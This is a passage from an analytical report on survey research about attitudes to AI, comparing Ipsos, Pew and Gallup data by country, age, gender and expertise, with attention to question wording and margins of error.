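Ipsos considered whether countries with younger populations are more positive about AI, but found that median age did not account for the pattern. It then pointed to trust in government, since many of the countries most excited about AI also trust their governments to regulate it, and the United States does not. Pew Research Center also found that individuals who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Neither finding shows which comes first, since people who already like AI may be less worried about how governments regulate it.

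Ipsos finds an economic explanation most compelling. In many of the most positive countries, people were much more likely to expect AI to improve the national economy than to harm it. In Singapore 57% expected an improvement, compared with 20% in Canada. But this explanation is nearly circular, because expecting AI to help the economy is itself a form of optimism about AI. It also doesn't fit South Korea, where only 29% expected AI to improve the economy, almost the same as in the United States (28%), yet 69% of South Koreans were excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans. Türkiye was similar to South Korea, with 31% expecting an improvement and 67% excited.

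The economic explanation would be more convincing if it rested on people's past experience rather than their expectations of AI. 凤凰网 relays such an argument about China. Over the past 20 years, technology brought many Chinese consumers mobile payments, online shopping and deliveries to places that had few shops, so they expect the next technology to help them as well. Americans have spent much of the same period arguing about social media's effect on teenagers, privacy and the power of a few companies. The article also mentions that people in a very competitive society take up AI for fear of falling behind. These ideas are plausible, but the AI Monitor has no questions that could test them. They also do not fit easily with the level of excitement in Japan, which modernized earlier than most of Asia but is closer to Europe in its excitement about AI.

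Another possibility is that people in hopeful countries are more positive about many things. The AI Monitor includes one item unrelated to AI, on whether people trust other people not to discriminate. In Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, about two thirds or more agreed, compared with a third in the United States. Acquiescence could explain this difference as well as a more trusting outlook could, and either would mean that answers about AI partly reflect a more general tendency. This explanation does not fit every country, since South Koreans trust other people no more than Americans do.

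### The 2026 edition

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition, found almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous about AI. In many cases, the same people felt both. The balance has changed little since the year before, when 52% were excited and 53% were nervous. People in Asia and Latin America were again more likely than others to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos subtitled the edition "The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens", but its summary describes a tension that has persisted.

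### A different question: Pew's international surveys

Pew's international surveys are a check on the AI Monitor because respondents have to weigh concern against excitement. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The median shares were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. "More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any country.

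Pew's result looks gloomier than the AI Monitor's, where excitement and nervousness are level, but the two are compatible. Many of the people who agree with both of Ipsos's statements would presumably choose "equally" in Pew's survey. Among Pew's respondents who lean one way, about twice as many lean towards concern as towards excitement. Ipsos can't detect this lean because it asks about the two feelings in separate statements.

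Americans are among the most worried in both surveys, with half of them mainly concerned in Pew's study, and Australians are close behind. South Koreans are among the least worried in both, and only 16% of them were mainly concerned in Pew's study, the lowest share of any country in it, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

The two surveys differ on other countries. In Pew's study, Italy tied with the United States for the highest concern, and about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned. In the AI Monitor, however, Italy and Brazil were less nervous than average and more excited than nervous. India showed the reverse pattern, with the second-highest nervousness in the AI Monitor (65%) and the second-lowest concern in Pew's study (19%).

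India's results are easier to reconcile. Equal shares of Indians told Ipsos that they were excited and that they were nervous, so a low share of people who are mainly concerned is no surprise. Ipsos's skewed sample may partly explain Brazil's results, but it cannot explain Italy's, because Ipsos considers its Italian sample representative. The wording may also contribute, since "products and services" could make people think of things they buy, while "increased use in daily life" could make them think of AI's effects on society. But the wording would have to affect Italians much more than Koreans. Rankings of single countries by anxiety are therefore fragile, including HAI's statement about India.

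Pew has since extended the work to 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026), published on 17 September 2026, compares results by age and between high-income and middle-income countries. Concern about AI was especially widespread in the high-income countries. This supports the broad split in the AI Monitor between wary rich countries and more hopeful poorer ones, although South Korea and Singapore show that wealth alone does not make people wary. Awareness of AI had grown, and concern had grown too, but only "in some places". The AI Monitor's changes from 2024 to 2025 were similarly uneven. Pew found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality as well as on jobs.

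These findings don't explain what makes people in the AI Monitor nervous, but a poll by the research company Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) described in June, gives some idea. The most common fears included losing jobs to AI, humans losing control of advanced systems, and misuse by people with bad intentions. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The poll also pointed to a growing gap between countries, with worries about white-collar and entry-level jobs in advanced economies.

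## Concern about AI in the United States, and the change among young adults

Americans were among the most worried people in Pew's 25-country study. Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults six times whether they feel more concerned, more excited or equally both about AI in daily life, the same question it used in that study. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. AI experts leaned towards excitement when they answered the question in 2024.

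### One jump and a plateau

Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six surveys:

| Dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12 to 18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12 to 18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9 to 15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22 to 28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

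In 2021, Pew worded the question differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after a sentence explaining what they do. The share of people who were mainly concerned hardly changed when Pew adopted the current wording a year later, but December 2022 is still the safer starting point for comparisons over time.

The samples shrank from 11,004 adults in December 2022 to 5,410 in 2024, 5,023 in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. The margin of error was 1.6 points in 2024 and 1.8 points in 2026. A change between two surveys has a wider margin than either survey alone, because both contain error. The margin for the change from 2024 to 2026 is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 2.4 points.

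By that standard, concern rose only once, by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the first of those surveys. Over the same period, the share answering "equally" fell by 10 points and the share mainly excited fell by 5. Concern has varied by no more than 2 points since then. The decline in excitement from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026 may or may not meet the standard. Margins of error are narrower for small shares, but rounding could account for up to a point of the decline.

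McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, write that Americans have become "increasingly worried" about AI over the years. That is true over the full five years, but over the past three, only some age groups have become more worried. In the AI Monitor, nervousness in the United States also jumped by 2023 and has barely changed since. Ipsos uses a different panel and question, so the plateau is unlikely to be a result of Pew's method. Pew started interviewing some panelists by telephone in 2024, but according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), only 126 of the 3,488 people in the latest survey answered that way.

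### What "equally" can hide

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not how strong either feeling is. A programmer who loves working with AI and fears losing her job to it might answer "equally". Someone who has barely thought about AI might give the same answer, because Pew offers no option for people who feel neither, and only about 1% skip the question.

For its 2025 report *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup asked nearly 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 28 whether AI made them excited, hopeful, anxious or angry. Of these, 17% reported at least one positive and one negative feeling, while 27% reported none of the four. If older adults are similar, Pew's "equally" group could include more people who are indifferent than torn.

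The share of people who are more concerned than excited can also rise without anyone becoming more worried. Someone who was equally concerned and excited will join this group if she loses her excitement, even if her concern stays the same. A rise in Pew's headline figure can therefore mean more concern, less excitement, or both.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* placed the 10% of people who were mainly excited about AI in June 2025 next to the 56% of AI experts who expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. The 10% does not measure how many people expect good things from AI. About one in six of the public gave a positive answer to the question the experts were asked, so the gap is still very large, but smaller than 10% and 56% suggest.

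### Opposite changes by age

The plateau since 2023 conceals large changes within age groups. McClain and Park give the share of each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
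| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The share of adults under 30 who are mainly concerned about AI has risen by 16 points in two years, and in 2026 it passed 50% for the first time. It was still 47% in June 2025, the date of the newest Pew survey of the public in the AI Index. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share has dropped by 12 points since 2023, a fall that McClain and Park do not discuss. The two changes roughly cancel out in the national figure.

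Pew provides margins of error for age groups only on request, but one can estimate them from the groups it does report. The margin is 2.8 points for the 1,513 Republicans and people who lean Republican, so it would be about 5 points for a group of 500, a plausible number of under-30s in a sample of this size. A change between two such groups would have to exceed about 7 points to fall outside the margin of error. The 16-point rise far exceeds that, and the latest year's 8-point rise slightly exceeds it.

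The membership of the youngest group also changed between 2024 and 2026. People who had been 28 and 29 left and two new years of 18-year-olds joined, which replaced about a sixth of the group. For this turnover alone to produce a rise of 16 points, nearly all the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned, and almost none of the people who left could have been. Most of the rise must therefore come from young adults who changed their minds.

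The share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 19% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, and the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by about as much. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern declined, but nearly all of the change was towards being equally concerned and excited. Only 8% of them were mainly excited in 2026, compared with 7% in 2023.

Greater familiarity does not seem to explain why this older group became less concerned. Its use of chatbots rose from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, but use rose more among people aged 30 to 49, from 41% to 61%, and their concern did not fall.

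### Use and expectations by age

The figures on chatbots come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. They surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for that survey puts the margin of error at 1.6 points. (Some of the growth since 2024 may be due to a change in the question, which used to go only to people who had heard of chatbots.)

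| | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Expect a negative impact on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect a positive impact on society | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Expect a negative impact on themselves | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Expect a positive impact on themselves | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |

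The youngest adults are the most likely to use chatbots at all, though people in their thirties and forties are about as likely to use them daily. Young adults are also the most confident users and the most likely to have heard a lot about chatbots, and one in five has used one for emotional support or advice. Yet they are the most likely both to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and to expect it to harm them personally.

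Part of the difference between young and old comes from how many people are unsure. On AI's personal impact, 29% of people over 64 answered "not sure", compared with 12% of those under 30. Among people who gave an opinion, similar shares of the youngest group (42%) and the oldest (39%) expected a negative impact on themselves. Young adults were more pessimistic about society, with 52% of those who gave an opinion expecting harm, compared with 43% or 44% in each of the older groups. Views on the pace of AI varied little by age, with between 61% and 65% of every group saying it was advancing too quickly.

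The table compares age groups, so it does not show that using AI makes people pessimistic. Within an age group, people who use AI more can be less pessimistic, as they are in Gallup's survey.

### Generation Z: less excited and angrier

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of Generation Z, the Americans born between 1997 and 2012, for the Walton Family Foundation, a philanthropy, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. From 24 February to 4 March 2026, 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 answered online. The survey used a probability sample, drawn from a panel that Gallup recruits at random. The 877 adults were panel members, and Gallup reached the 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through parents on the panel. The margin of error is 3.6 percentage points.

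Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me". The table gives the shares who agreed or strongly agreed:

| Feeling | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% |
| Curious | Not asked | 49% |

A change of more than about 5 points between the two surveys would exceed the error, even if the larger 2025 survey had the same margin as the 2026 one. Excitement, hope and anger all changed by more than that, but anxiety did not. This fits one possible reading of Pew's series, in which young adults shift towards concern largely because they have lost enthusiasm. Pew's question does not capture the change in anger, because anger is not the same as concern.

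The curiosity item added in 2026 could account for some of the drop in excitement. A teenager mildly interested in AI could express that only by agreeing with "excited" or "hopeful" in 2025, but "curious" would have suited her better in 2026. The new item could not explain the rise in anger.

People who use AI more feel much better about it. Among daily users, 44% were excited, 28% anxious and 18% angry. Among people who never use it, 4% were excited, 60% anxious and 59% angry. Good experiences may make people like AI, but people who dislike it probably also avoid it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. About half of the generation used AI at least weekly, compared with 47% the year before, so a drop in use does not explain the change in mood.

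Even among daily users, excitement fell 18 points and hope fell 11. Gallup states in its closing remarks that negative sentiment is also rising among frequent users, but this does not match its results, in which daily users' anxiety and anger were about the same as a year earlier.

The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) came out on 9 April, four days before the AI Index. The survey does not appear in the Index's opinion chapter, although readers of the press could easily think it does. The Next Web covered both in one article, and its introduction mentions Generation Z's anger directly after naming the Index.

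### Possible reasons

None of these surveys asked young people why their view of AI had worsened. The reasons can only be inferred from their answers to other questions, which show what they worry about but not what changed their minds.

Jobs are the most obvious possible reason for the change among young adults. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, a larger rise than in any other age group. But 72% of people aged 50 to 64 expected the same, and they had become less concerned about AI overall. This suggests that either expecting job losses troubles people more when most of their career is ahead of them, or something besides jobs is worrying young adults.

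Gallup's results for young workers also suggest concern about jobs. The share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. According to The Next Web, Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski attributed the rising anger to worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that the oldest members of the generation were the angriest. This is plausible, especially because employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the adults surveyed also use AI less than the school students do, and people who use it less are angrier, so age and work may not fully explain the anger.

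In a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3% had lost a job because of AI and 24% knew someone who had (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). The second figure may matter more for the general mood.

Young adults also worry about how AI affects their minds. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 25% of under-30s thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it. Among chatbot users, 31% of under-30s reported this harm, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those 65 and over. McClain and Park add that young adults largely expect AI to make human connection harder to find.

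Gallup found similar worries about learning. Eight in ten respondents thought AI was likely to make learning more difficult, but the question was about "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster", wording that suggests a shortcut and may have influenced the answers. Gallup also reported that 49% expected AI to hurt their critical thinking in 2025 and 42% in 2026, a difference it does not consider significant. This fear is widespread but not clearly growing, so it is a poor explanation for the new anger.

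### When the question names a task

The phrase "AI in daily life" is broad, and answers change a lot when a question is more specific. The 3,488 people in the June 2026 survey that produced the 52% also answered questions about healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable.

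Discomfort was also at 60% in 2022, when 39% were comfortable, according to IT-Online. The 9-point drop in comfort since then may be due to some people choosing "not sure" who would once have picked "comfortable". Pew seems to have offered that option only the second time, because the two answers add up to 99% in 2022 but only 90% in 2026.

Yam and colleagues also listed eight tasks and asked whether AI should do each one alone, do it with final human review, or have no part in it. For translation, 52% accepted AI with human review, 26% accepted AI alone, and 12% wanted no AI. A solid majority also accepted AI for scheduling appointments. About half or more would let it analyze scans or explain lab results if a person checked the work. Decisions on insurance claims met the most resistance, with 46% wanting AI to have no part in them and 5% willing to let it decide alone.

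The survey supports two different headlines, each accurate for the tasks it refers to. Pew called its report "Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls", while CBS News covered the same answers under the headline "Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims".

People appear to be more comfortable with AI even in diagnosis when the survey question mentions a human reviewer. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them. When Pew asked people about their own care without specifying that the AI could be overruled, 60% were uncomfortable. The polls differ in sample and wording, so comparing them does not cleanly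 measure the effect of a reviewer, but the difference is in the same direction as Pew's results by task.

People also care more about being told that AI is being used when the stakes are higher. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) drew on the same June survey. According to EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*, 81% wanted their provider to tell them when AI is used to make a diagnosis, 64% when it is used to order prescription refills and 56% when it is used to schedule an appointment.

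People can accept AI in healthcare without being optimistic about its effects. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that only 10% thought AI would improve the relationship between patients and doctors, while 47% thought it would make it worse. Opinion on patients' health was evenly split, with 37% expecting better outcomes from AI, 36% worse ones and 26% little difference. Views differed sharply by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better outcomes but only 25% of those with lower incomes.

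The overall split on health outcomes has barely changed since 2022, but the age groups have again diverged. The share of under-30s who expect worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by 8 points to 42%, while 26% expected worse ones. These older adults are also the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, at 59%.

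## Experts and the US public compared: the Pew survey behind the 50-point gap

In 2024 Pew asked both AI experts and the US public its question about concern and excitement, and the two groups gave nearly opposite answers. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of US adults. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of US adults. In both groups, 38% were equally concerned and excited. The 50-point gap on how people do their jobs comes from the same pair of surveys, so how to interpret it depends a lot on whom Pew counted as an expert.

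### How Pew found its experts

Because there is no list of AI experts to sample at random, Pew Research Center made its own from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Its researchers took names from the published proceedings, or from speaker lists if there were no proceedings, and removed anyone who seemed to live outside the United States. This left 8,377 people. The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 completed the survey. That is about 13% of those with an address, but Pew puts the response rate at 12% because it also counts the people it could not contact. Two screening questions at the start removed 29 people who did not live in the United States, did not work on AI, or declined to answer.

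Experts were hard to recruit. The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August, drew very few responses. Pew paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation, and tested a $25 gift card by offering it to a random half of 400 people. It then offered the card to everyone in the main round, which began on 3 October. Most of the expert responses therefore probably date from October 2024, about two months after the public's.

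The experts' response rate of 12% is not low for a poll, and it is well above the cumulative 3% for Pew's survey of the public. But Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so nothing corrects for differences between the experts who replied and those who did not. Experts who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about it, and Pew's 3.1-point margin of error for the experts does not account for that.

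If experts who expected AI to improve how people do their jobs were twice as likely to reply as other experts, the true share who held this view among everyone invited would be about 57% instead of 73%, and the gap with the public would be about 34 points instead of 50. For the true share to be as low as the public's 23%, the hopeful experts would have to have been about nine times as likely to reply. Selective replies could therefore have inflated the gap a good deal, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

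### Which experts

The 21 conferences included large research meetings, such as NeurIPS and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and meetings on ethics and social effects, such as FAccT, which covers the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems. They also included trade events, such as the AI Summit New York and World Summit AI, and smaller meetings on AI in finance, healthcare and government. To reach groups with few members in the field, Pew included the meetings that NeurIPS hosts for them, such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI.

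This method misses people who work on AI but neither publish nor give talks, probably including many of the engineers who build commercial products. It also misses researchers who presented only at conferences outside the list, such as ICML and ICLR, two of the largest in machine learning. The best-known finding is about work, but none of the 21 conferences was devoted to labor economics. The experts know how AI systems function or how organizations use them, but most have no special knowledge of how technology changes jobs.

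Pew does not publish the number of names from each conference, but academics probably dominated the list, because a big research conference has thousands of authors and a trade event has far fewer speakers. Among those who responded, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, 4% at nonprofits and 2% in government, according to Pew Research Center. The typical "AI expert" in this survey is a young academic, quite possibly one still finishing a doctorate. Current students made up 40% of respondents, and 40% were under 30 (presumably largely the same people). About two thirds had worked on AI for less than ten years.

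The survey is therefore a poor guide to opinion inside the leading AI companies, and it wasn't meant to be one. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether these experts represent all AI experts.

### The ten areas

Pew asked experts and the US public what impact AI would have on ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. Both groups saw the same wording and answer options, so their answers are directly comparable. Stanford HAI charts only the shares who expected a positive impact. The table adds the shares who expected a negative one, from Pew's detailed results. Most of the negative figures are sums of two rounded numbers and may be a point off.

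| Area | Positive, experts | Positive, public | Gap in points | Negative, experts | Negative, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 | 9% | 36% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 | 9% | 31% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 | 4% | 19% |
| K-12 education (primary and secondary schools) | 61% | 24% | 37 | 20% | 34% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 | 28% | 39% |
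| The environment | 36% | 20% | 16 | 38% | 25% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 | 43% | 47% |
| The criminal justice system | 32% | 19% | 13 | 31% | 32% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 | 56% | 51% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 | 61% | 50% |

In every area, experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect. But they were also more likely to expect harm to elections, the news and the environment, and about equally likely to expect harm to criminal justice.

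The environment is the clearest case. Experts and the public differ mainly in how many people have a view on it. Experts were 16 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect and 13 points more likely to expect a negative one. This is possible because 30% of the public answered "not sure", compared with 5% of the experts. Among people who gave an opinion, 38% of experts and 29% of the public expected a positive effect, while 40% of experts and 36% of the public expected a negative one.

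Subtracting the negative share from the positive share gives the balance of opinion. On jobs, it is +64 for experts and −13 for the public. The two groups are also on opposite sides on the economy, schools and the arts. Both are positive about medical care, at +80 for experts and +25 for the public. On news they are almost identical, at −38 and −41. On elections, experts are more negative than the public, at −50 compared with −41.

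Public uncertainty explains little of the gap on jobs. Only 13% of US adults were unsure, and leaving out everyone who was unsure narrows the gap from 50 points to about 48. Uncertainty explains more of the gap on medical care, where 17% of the public were unsure and leaving out the unsure narrows the gap from 40 points to about 34.

Pew asked each person about only five of the ten areas, so the 73% comes from 484 experts. The gap on jobs therefore has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The 2-point gap on elections could easily be zero. No one who rated AI's effect on jobs also rated its effect on the economy, so the survey cannot show whether experts who are hopeful about one are also hopeful about the other.

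#### Wider gaps elsewhere in the survey

The gap on jobs is the widest of the ten, but the survey found wider gaps on other questions. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, 74% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public, a gap of 57 points. Experts were also more likely than the public to think that AI would benefit them personally more than it would harm them (76% compared with 24%, a gap of 52 points).

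The productivity result suggests that many experts were thinking of AI helping people get more work done when they answered the question about jobs. That is compatible with there being fewer jobs, which 39% of the same experts expected. One software engineer Pew interviewed was excited about automating code, although this competed with the engineer's own job.

Experts were not optimistic about everything. Only 22% thought it highly likely that AI would make people happier, and 35% thought it unlikely. One in five thought AI was highly likely to cause major harm to humans, compared with 35% of the public.

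Experts rated AI more highly than the public did on some tasks and less highly on others. Pew asked whether the AI of the time would do certain tasks better or worse than the people whose job it is to do them. 51% of experts thought AI would drive better, compared with 19% of the public. But 62% of experts thought it would be worse at writing a song, compared with 43% of the public, and 47% thought it would be worse at writing a news story, compared with 41%. Experts gave more definite answers in both directions because fewer of them chose "not sure".

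### Elections and personal relationships

In a chapter highlight on the ten areas, Stanford HAI says that experts and the public disagree on almost every subject but agree that AI "will hurt elections and personal relationships". The Next Web and other outlets repeated this sentence. The accompanying chart cannot support it because the chart leaves out negative answers, and a low share of positive answers does not show that people expect harm. For example, only 20% of the public expected AI to be good for the environment, but only 25% expected it to be bad.

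Pew's full results support what the sentence says about elections. Among experts, 61% expected a negative effect, as did half of the public. Most of the others were unsure or expected good and bad effects to balance. Many in both groups chose "very negative" (28% of experts and 30% of the public).

The claim about personal relationships is weaker. Both groups most often expected a negative effect, but less than half of each did (43% of experts and 47% of the public). The groups also differed more than the highlight implies, with 22% of experts and 7% of the public expecting AI to improve relationships. Equal good and harm was the expectation of 26% of experts and 21% of the public, and 24% of the public were unsure.

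News would have been a better second example. More than half of each group expected AI to make the news worse, and the shares expecting a positive effect differed by 8 points, about half the gap on relationships. In the body of the chapter, HAI writes more carefully that optimism is low for elections, news and relationships. A more accurate highlight would be that both groups mostly expect harm to elections and the news, and lean towards expecting harm to relationships.

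HAI's claim that the groups "disagree on nearly everything" is also too strong. It fits work, the economy, medicine and schools, but is less accurate for criminal justice and the environment, and the two groups gave almost the same answer to several questions.

### Divisions among the experts

#### Men and women

The largest division Pew found among experts was between men and women. Asked about AI's effect on the country over 20 years, 63% of male experts expected it to be positive, compared with 36% of female experts. More of the women expected an equal mix of good and bad (36%) than a negative effect (23%). Among the men, 12% expected a negative effect.

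| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More likely to benefit than be harmed personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 89% | 72% | 54% | 34% |
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

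Views of AI differ widely by both expertise and gender, and more by expertise than by gender. Female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public in every row of the table. But the expert-public gap on AI's effect on the country is 41 points among men and 24 among women, so a single figure for "experts" hides a large difference between male and female experts.

The sample included only about 210 female experts, and only about half of them were asked about any one of the ten areas. The margin of error for female experts is about 7 points on questions that everyone answered and nearly 10 points on the others. Most of the differences between male and female experts are larger than that. For example, 68% of male experts and 42% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on schools, and 43% and 18% expected a positive effect on the environment.

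Among the AI experts Pew Research Center surveyed, women were far more concerned than men about bias, misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information, but about equally concerned about job losses and impersonation. Half of the male experts thought AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts.

#### What an even split would change

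Because men and women in the field disagree so much, the figure for all experts depends on how many of each answered. The published percentages are enough to work this out. If *m* is the share of men, the average of the two groups must equal the overall result:

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56

This gives *m* = 20/27, or 74%, which matches Pew's table of respondents (74% men, 21% women and 5% who gave another answer or none).

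If the expert sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would expect a positive effect on the country, halfway between 63% and 36%. The public figure is 17%, and Pew had already weighted that sample to match the population by gender. The gap would shrink from 39 points to about 33, so the expert sample's gender balance accounts for roughly a sixth of it.

The same correction lowers the expert share by 3 or 4 points for medical care and the economy, and by about 6 for schools and the environment. Correcting the jobs figure by a similar amount would leave a gap of around 45 points.

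Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the question. An even split estimates what experts would think if half of them were women, not what the field thinks now. Men hold a large majority of computing jobs, so the unadjusted 56% may be closer to the field's current view, though no one has the figures to check.

Some other adjustments widen the gap. Experts at private companies were more hopeful about AI's effect on the country (63%) than those at universities (55%). A sample drawn half from each would give 59%. If most people who work on AI are employed by companies, as seems likely, Pew's academic sample understates how hopeful the field is.

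Race could also explain part of the gap. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public sample, who were mainly English speakers, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public overall. Giving the public the same racial make-up as the experts would raise that 17% to about 24%. Pew's tables break down the results by one characteristic at a time, so readers cannot apply all these corrections at once, but no single correction removes as much as a quarter of the gap.

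Age made little difference among the experts. Of those under 30, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 54% of those aged 45 and over. The many students in the sample are a fair reason to question the label "expert", but they probably did not change this result much.

#### Universities and companies

Experts at universities and in industry disagreed most about the companies that develop AI. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public's view was close to that of the university experts, with 59% lacking confidence.

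The figure for all experts was 55%, but it depends heavily on how many academics answered. If equal numbers had answered from universities and companies, it would have been about 50%. Pew's data do not show why the two groups differ. People in industry may know more about how companies test their products, or they may be reluctant to criticize their employers. It may also be that people who distrust companies prefer to work elsewhere.

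The two groups were closer on the government's ability to regulate AI, in which 56% of university experts and 48% of industry experts had little or no confidence. The sample included only about 210 industry experts, so the 8-point difference is at the edge of the margin of error, and Pew Research Center describes their views as similar.

### Where experts and the public agree

Pew Research Center gave the agreement between experts and the public nearly as much prominence as their disagreement, but the agreement has attracted less attention. The two groups agree more on how society should handle AI than on what they expect AI to do.

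#### Personal control

Nearly equal shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Only 23% of experts and 14% of the public thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI is used in their lives.

The similarity between the shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) who wanted more control is partly a coincidence, however. Experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38%, compared with 19% of the public), while 26% of the public and only 4% of experts were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, about three quarters of the public wanted more control, compared with about 60% of experts.

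The experts were also divided. Among the women, 67% wanted more control, compared with 54% of the men. The figure was 61% for experts at universities and 50% for those at companies.

#### Regulation

Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
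| Will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

(The text of Pew Research Center's report swaps the two "not sure" figures. The table follows the detailed results.)

This is the most striking agreement in the survey, because one might expect people who work on a technology to resist rules on it. Experts were somewhat more likely than the public to fear too much regulation, but twice as many experts feared too little as feared too much. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans feared too little regulation.

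Pew asked about a general worry, not a particular law, and people who want stricter rules may have very different rules in mind. An expert worried about bias and a member of the public worried about unemployment would both answer "not far enough". The surveys also took place before the November 2024 presidential election, and both groups' views on what the government should do could have changed under the new administration.

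#### False information and other worries

Seven in ten experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. In both groups, 55% were this concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

| Extremely or very concerned about | Experts | Public | Public minus experts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | −4 |
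| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% | 6 |
| Misuse of personal information | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% | 13 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |

(Some of these figures are sums of rounded numbers.)

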